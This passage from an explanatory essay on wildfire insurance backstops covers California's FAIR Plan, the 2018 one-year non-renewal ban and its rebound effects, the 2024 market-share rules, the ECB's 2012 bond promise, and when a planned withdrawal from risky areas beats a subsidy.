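Insurers of last resort cover people whom private insurers refuse. *Last Resort Insurance* (Taylor, Turland and Weill, 2025), a Dallas Fed working paper, traces them to 1968, when 26 states set up plans after riots led insurers to retreat from inner cities. Today 34 states have one. California's FAIR Plan is a pool run on behalf of all property insurers in the state.

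The FAIR Plan replaces only part of the coverage an owner loses when a standard policy ends. *Wildfire Insurance Availability as a Risk Signal* (You, Kousky and Atreya, 2024) reports that in 2021 the average FAIR Plan policy cost $1,900 a year and covered $505,000, while the average standard policy cost $1,400 and covered $927,000. The FAIR Plan also covers fewer kinds of damage. But it can satisfy mortgage lenders, so losing a standard policy is less likely to prevent an owner from selling the house.

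A backstop can create its own feedback loop. *When Disaster Risk Becomes a Cost of Living* (deRitis and Saleh, 2026) reports that the FAIR Plan had 684,000 policies and $750 billion of insured property by the end of 2025. When its losses exceed its funds, the plan charges private insurers in proportion to their market share, and they pass the cost on to customers across the state. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, it charged them $1 billion. Taylor and colleagues point out that even insurers with no customers in fire-prone areas had to pay. As the plan grows, insurers therefore have more reason to reduce their business across the state, which sends the plan more customers.

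Some backstops work without paying out. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB offered to buy the short-term government bonds of countries that accepted a reform programme, with no limit set in advance. It never bought any under this scheme. The economists Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza estimated that the announcements lowered two-year interest rates in Italy and Spain by about two percentage points. The studies of individual downgrades in those years found effects of hundredths of a percentage point.

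If a central bank promises to always buy a government's bonds, investors who fear only that others will stop lending have no reason to sell. The promise can therefore remove the high-interest fixed point, though it can't make an insolvent government solvent. Greece had already restructured its debt when the European Central Bank made such a promise in 2012.

California has a smaller example, a fund that covers claims against people who carry out controlled burns. The California Department of Insurance's *Natural Catastrophe Resiliency Study Information and Recommendations* (2026) calls it successful because it has reassured the market without yet having to pay any claims. The FAIR Plan, by contrast, faced about $4 billion in losses from the 2025 fires, because the danger was real. Lower payouts from a backstop suggest that more of the forecast was self-fulfilling, although a fund can also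 go unused through luck.

### California's one-year ban on non-renewals

A 2018 California law temporarily stops insurers from dropping homes because of wildfire risk. After a fire that leads to a state of emergency, the ban applies for one year in the zip codes that burned and those next to them. The state first used it in October 2019.

Taylor and colleagues studied the bans that followed the 2019 and 2020 fires. They left out the zip codes that burned, because a fire changes the local insurance market with or without a ban, and compared unburned zip codes under a ban with neighbouring ones outside it. Where a fire stopped was largely a matter of chance, so the two groups should otherwise have followed similar paths. The researchers also excluded comparison areas served mainly by the insurers with the most business under the ban, since those companies might have changed their practices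 everywhere.

While the ban lasted, insurers dropped about 50 fewer policies per zip code, a fall of 26%. The following year they dropped about 150 more, a rise of 80%. Over the two years, the protected areas therefore had about 100 more non-renewals per zip code than they would have had without the ban. The rebound may have been larger, because insurers must give 75 days' notice, and a customer who switches during that time counts as having left voluntarily.

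Taylor and colleagues report no discernible effect on the FAIR Plan in their abstract, but in the introduction and results they estimate about 100 extra FAIR Plan policies per zip code the year after the ban, and their conclusion also describes an increase. The detailed results are more reliable than the abstract. They also show FAIR Plan policies rising during the ban itself, perhaps because insurers could still refuse new customers. The estimate that private insurers lost 200 policies per zip code is weaker, because private policy numbers were already diverging before the ban.

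The ban also affected areas outside its boundaries. Where the most restricted insurers dominated the market, companies sold about 100 fewer new policies per zip code and dropped about 50 fewer existing ones. Taylor and colleagues call this a "market freeze". They also write in the introduction that FAIR Plan enrolment rose sharply in these areas, but it was already rising faster there before the ban, and the effect disappears in their closer comparisons.

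The rebound happened because a year of insurance does not make a house less likely to burn, so insurers had the same forecast when the ban ended. In the grant town, the floor worked because the money lowered the risk, which then lowered the forecast. A temporary limit on insurers needs a similar change before it expires, such as owners fireproofing their houses or regulators letting prices rise.

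In 2025 the Kent Clark Center asked a panel of leading American economists about a one-year ban after the Los Angeles fires. Twenty-one agreed that the ban would substantially reduce the longer-term supply of private insurance in the affected areas, 19 were uncertain and one disagreed. Robert Shimer, who agreed, added that without price caps the main effect would be higher premiums.

That ban was expiring in January 2026 (National Mortgage Professional, *One Year Later*, 2026). In a May fact sheet, the California Department of Insurance (2026) said there had been no mass non-renewals, but it gave no count, and many of the policies had not yet come up for renewal.

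The ban seems to have delayed a warning to home buyers, judging by the results of a study by You and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the ban itself acted as a warning and put off buyers, but in slides presenting the results, You and colleagues attribute the warning to the loss of insurance cover. In 111 zip codes where the ban ended in October 2020, owners of fire-prone homes who were planning to move became over 60% less likely to choose another high-risk home. Across California, as insurers accepted fewer new customers after the fires of 2017 and 2018, mortgage applications for high-risk homes fell and the prices of those homes dropped by 2% to 3%. Applications for safer homes in the same communities rose.

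People may also have been avoiding insurance problems rather than fire risk. Gellman (2024), in *Discussion of "Wildfire Insurance Availability as a Risk Signal"*, mentions five professors who had insurance problems at their high-risk homes and cared more about the hassle than the danger. One expected the house to burn down but stayed because "we just need space for the dogs".

### Rules that last longer

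California's rules of December 2024 set a minimum for major insurers' coverage of wildfire-distressed areas and give insurers more freedom to raise prices. Insurers may now base their rates on catastrophe models, which simulate possible future fires, and pass the cost of reinsurance on to customers. In return, according to the California Department of Insurance's *In a California "first," Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (2024), a major insurer's share of the market in those areas must be at least 85% of its statewide share. An insurer with 10% of the state's market would need 8.5% of the market in those areas.

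One argument for the rules is that better forecasts can make insurers less likely to leave. UC San Diego's *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change* describes a study that reconstructed six insurers' pricing formulas. Insurers with cruder data raised their prices more steeply in risky places, apparently because they feared attracting homes that better-informed rivals had priced higher or turned away. If regulators also limit price increases, insurers with cruder data may leave instead.

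The floor protects less than it appears to, because it falls with the insurer's statewide share. If the company cuts that share from 10% to 6%, its minimum in distressed areas falls to 5.1%. Sumagaysay (2026) reports in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* that insurers can also comply by increasing the number of their policies in these areas by 5%, or by taking a similar number of customers from the FAIR Plan. Only five of the ten companies that had sought price increases under the rules had promised to sell more policies, and some of the others said they already met the 85% requirement.

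The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog counted 12,189 promised policies between January 2025 and September 2026, which is less than 2% of the number in the FAIR Plan. The insurance department called the count "incomplete and premature".

The FAIR Plan shrank by 4,951 home policies in October 2026, its first decline on record, according to Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026). The department partly credits the new rules. But CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%* (2026) reports that the plan raised its prices by an average of 29.1% in mid-October, which would have driven some customers away even without those rules. The figures don't show how many of the 17,492 departing policies were replaced by full private cover.

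The Community Reinvestment Act imposes a mild duty to serve on banks. Regulators examine how well each bank lends in the communities where it operates, including poorer neighbourhoods, but set no quota. A bad record can block a bank's application, for instance to merge or open a branch. Some of the best evidence on the Act's effects comes from Philadelphia, where a change in official area boundaries in 2014 removed some neighbourhoods from its target group. Ding and Nakamura found that home-purchase lending there by banks subject to the Act fell by more than 10%, and that lenders outside the Act made up about half of the loss. The duty therefore raised total lending, but by less than the banks' figures alone suggest.

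The duty may become lighter. Covington's *The 2026 OCC FDIC Community Reinvestment Act Proposal* (2026) explains that the OCC and the FDIC want to raise the size thresholds in the rules, which could move hundreds of banks into a smaller size class. The Federal Reserve, the third federal bank regulator, did not join them.

European rules on sovereign ratings, in force since 2013, restrict only when ratings are published. An agency must announce its publication dates a year ahead, and can set no more than three a year for ratings that a government did not request. It must publish on a Friday after markets close, unless it can justify an exception. This gives investors a weekend to consider a rating before they trade, but it doesn't change how strongly they respond to it.

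The limit on dates would have done little to help Greece. Three agencies with three dates a year each could have issued about 20 downgrades between December 2009 and March 2012, and Greece received 18. Announcing the dates in advance may also encourage investors to sell before them. The rules' effect is hard to measure because they began after the ECB's promise had calmed the markets.

### Who pays for a limit

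In the example of the 100 homes, an insurer that has to charge everyone the same price must charge $1,500 to break even. Owners of safe homes then pay $500 more than their expected claims, and owners of dangerous ones pay $4,500 less. Voters may be willing to support a struggling town in this way, but the subsidy depends on where a house is, not on its owner's income. California's one-year ban had most of its effect in zip codes with higher incomes, so it mainly protected people who could better afford to lose their policies.

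Limits on an allocator can also put its finances at risk. Jane Kim, who won the November 2026 election for California insurance commissioner, plans to review the 2024 rules (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*). She wants a public fund to guarantee wildfire cover for every home. *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance* (Ding, 2026) puts the fund at $3 billion to $6 billion. With this guarantee, access to fire cover would no longer depend on insurers' forecasts. But insurers had paid consumers $22.4 billion for the Los Angeles fires by November 2025, so a similar disaster could exhaust the fund unless it had reinsurance or could borrow.

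The California Department of Insurance, under Kim's predecessor, warned that if fire cover were separate from ordinary home insurance, some people would go without it. Fewer than 2% of Californian households have flood insurance, which is already sold separately.

The most serious drawback of guaranteed cover is that it can keep people in danger. The 2018 Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed nearly 19,000 properties in and around Paradise, California, according to Resources for the Future's *Insurance Availability and Affordability under Increasing Wildfire Risk in California*. Guaranteed cover makes it easier to rebuild and add new homes in such places. Regulators can reduce this danger by making the guarantee conditional on safer building. A study cited by the California Department of Insurance found that rebuilding Los Angeles to a wildfire-resistant standard would cut average annual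 losses by more than 30%. Safer building lowers the risk itself, so insurers' forecasts of losses should eventually fall too.

### When planned withdrawal is better

A floor is a poor remedy if even the full resource would leave a place in serious trouble. In the previous section, the grant lowered Arden's risk of decline only from 80% to 75%. Paying 60% of the grant indefinitely would keep people in a town that is still likely to fail, while their homes lose value and moving becomes harder. The government could instead plan a withdrawal, in which it announces when support will end, keeps services running until then and pays residents to move.

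The cost depends on how long a floor would have to last. Suppose keeping a $300,000 house insured takes a public subsidy of $4,500 a year. With future costs discounted at 5% a year, paying this forever is equivalent to spending $90,000 today, far less than buying the house. The two options cost the same when the subsidy is $15,000 a year. If growing danger raises the subsidy by 3% a year, they cost the same when it starts at $6,000. These sums leave out residents' attachment to their homes, which favours a floor, and the risk to their lives, which favours moving.

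Compensation should be based on what homes were worth before insurers began to withdraw. If their departure has cut the price of a house from $300,000 to $240,000, an offer of $240,000 makes the owner bear a loss that the forecast helped to cause. After the Christchurch earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, New Zealand's government offered to buy about 8,000 properties on badly damaged land, and it based its offers for insured homes on official valuations from 2007. Someone who bought cheaply after the insurers left has a weaker claim to the old price. Tenants have no house to sell, so they need separate payments.

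The offer should cover whole streets where possible. If only half the residents leave, the rest will have to pay for services that cost nearly as much as before, as happened in Detroit.

A planned withdrawal deliberately makes a forecast of decline come true and is very hard to reverse, so the ministry should first check whether its own earlier cuts made the grant so ineffective in Arden. If it can't tell, and nobody's life is at risk, several years of full funding would be a reasonable test. On a flood plain or a hillside that burns repeatedly, residents could die during the test, so the ministry should offer to buy their homes before starting one.
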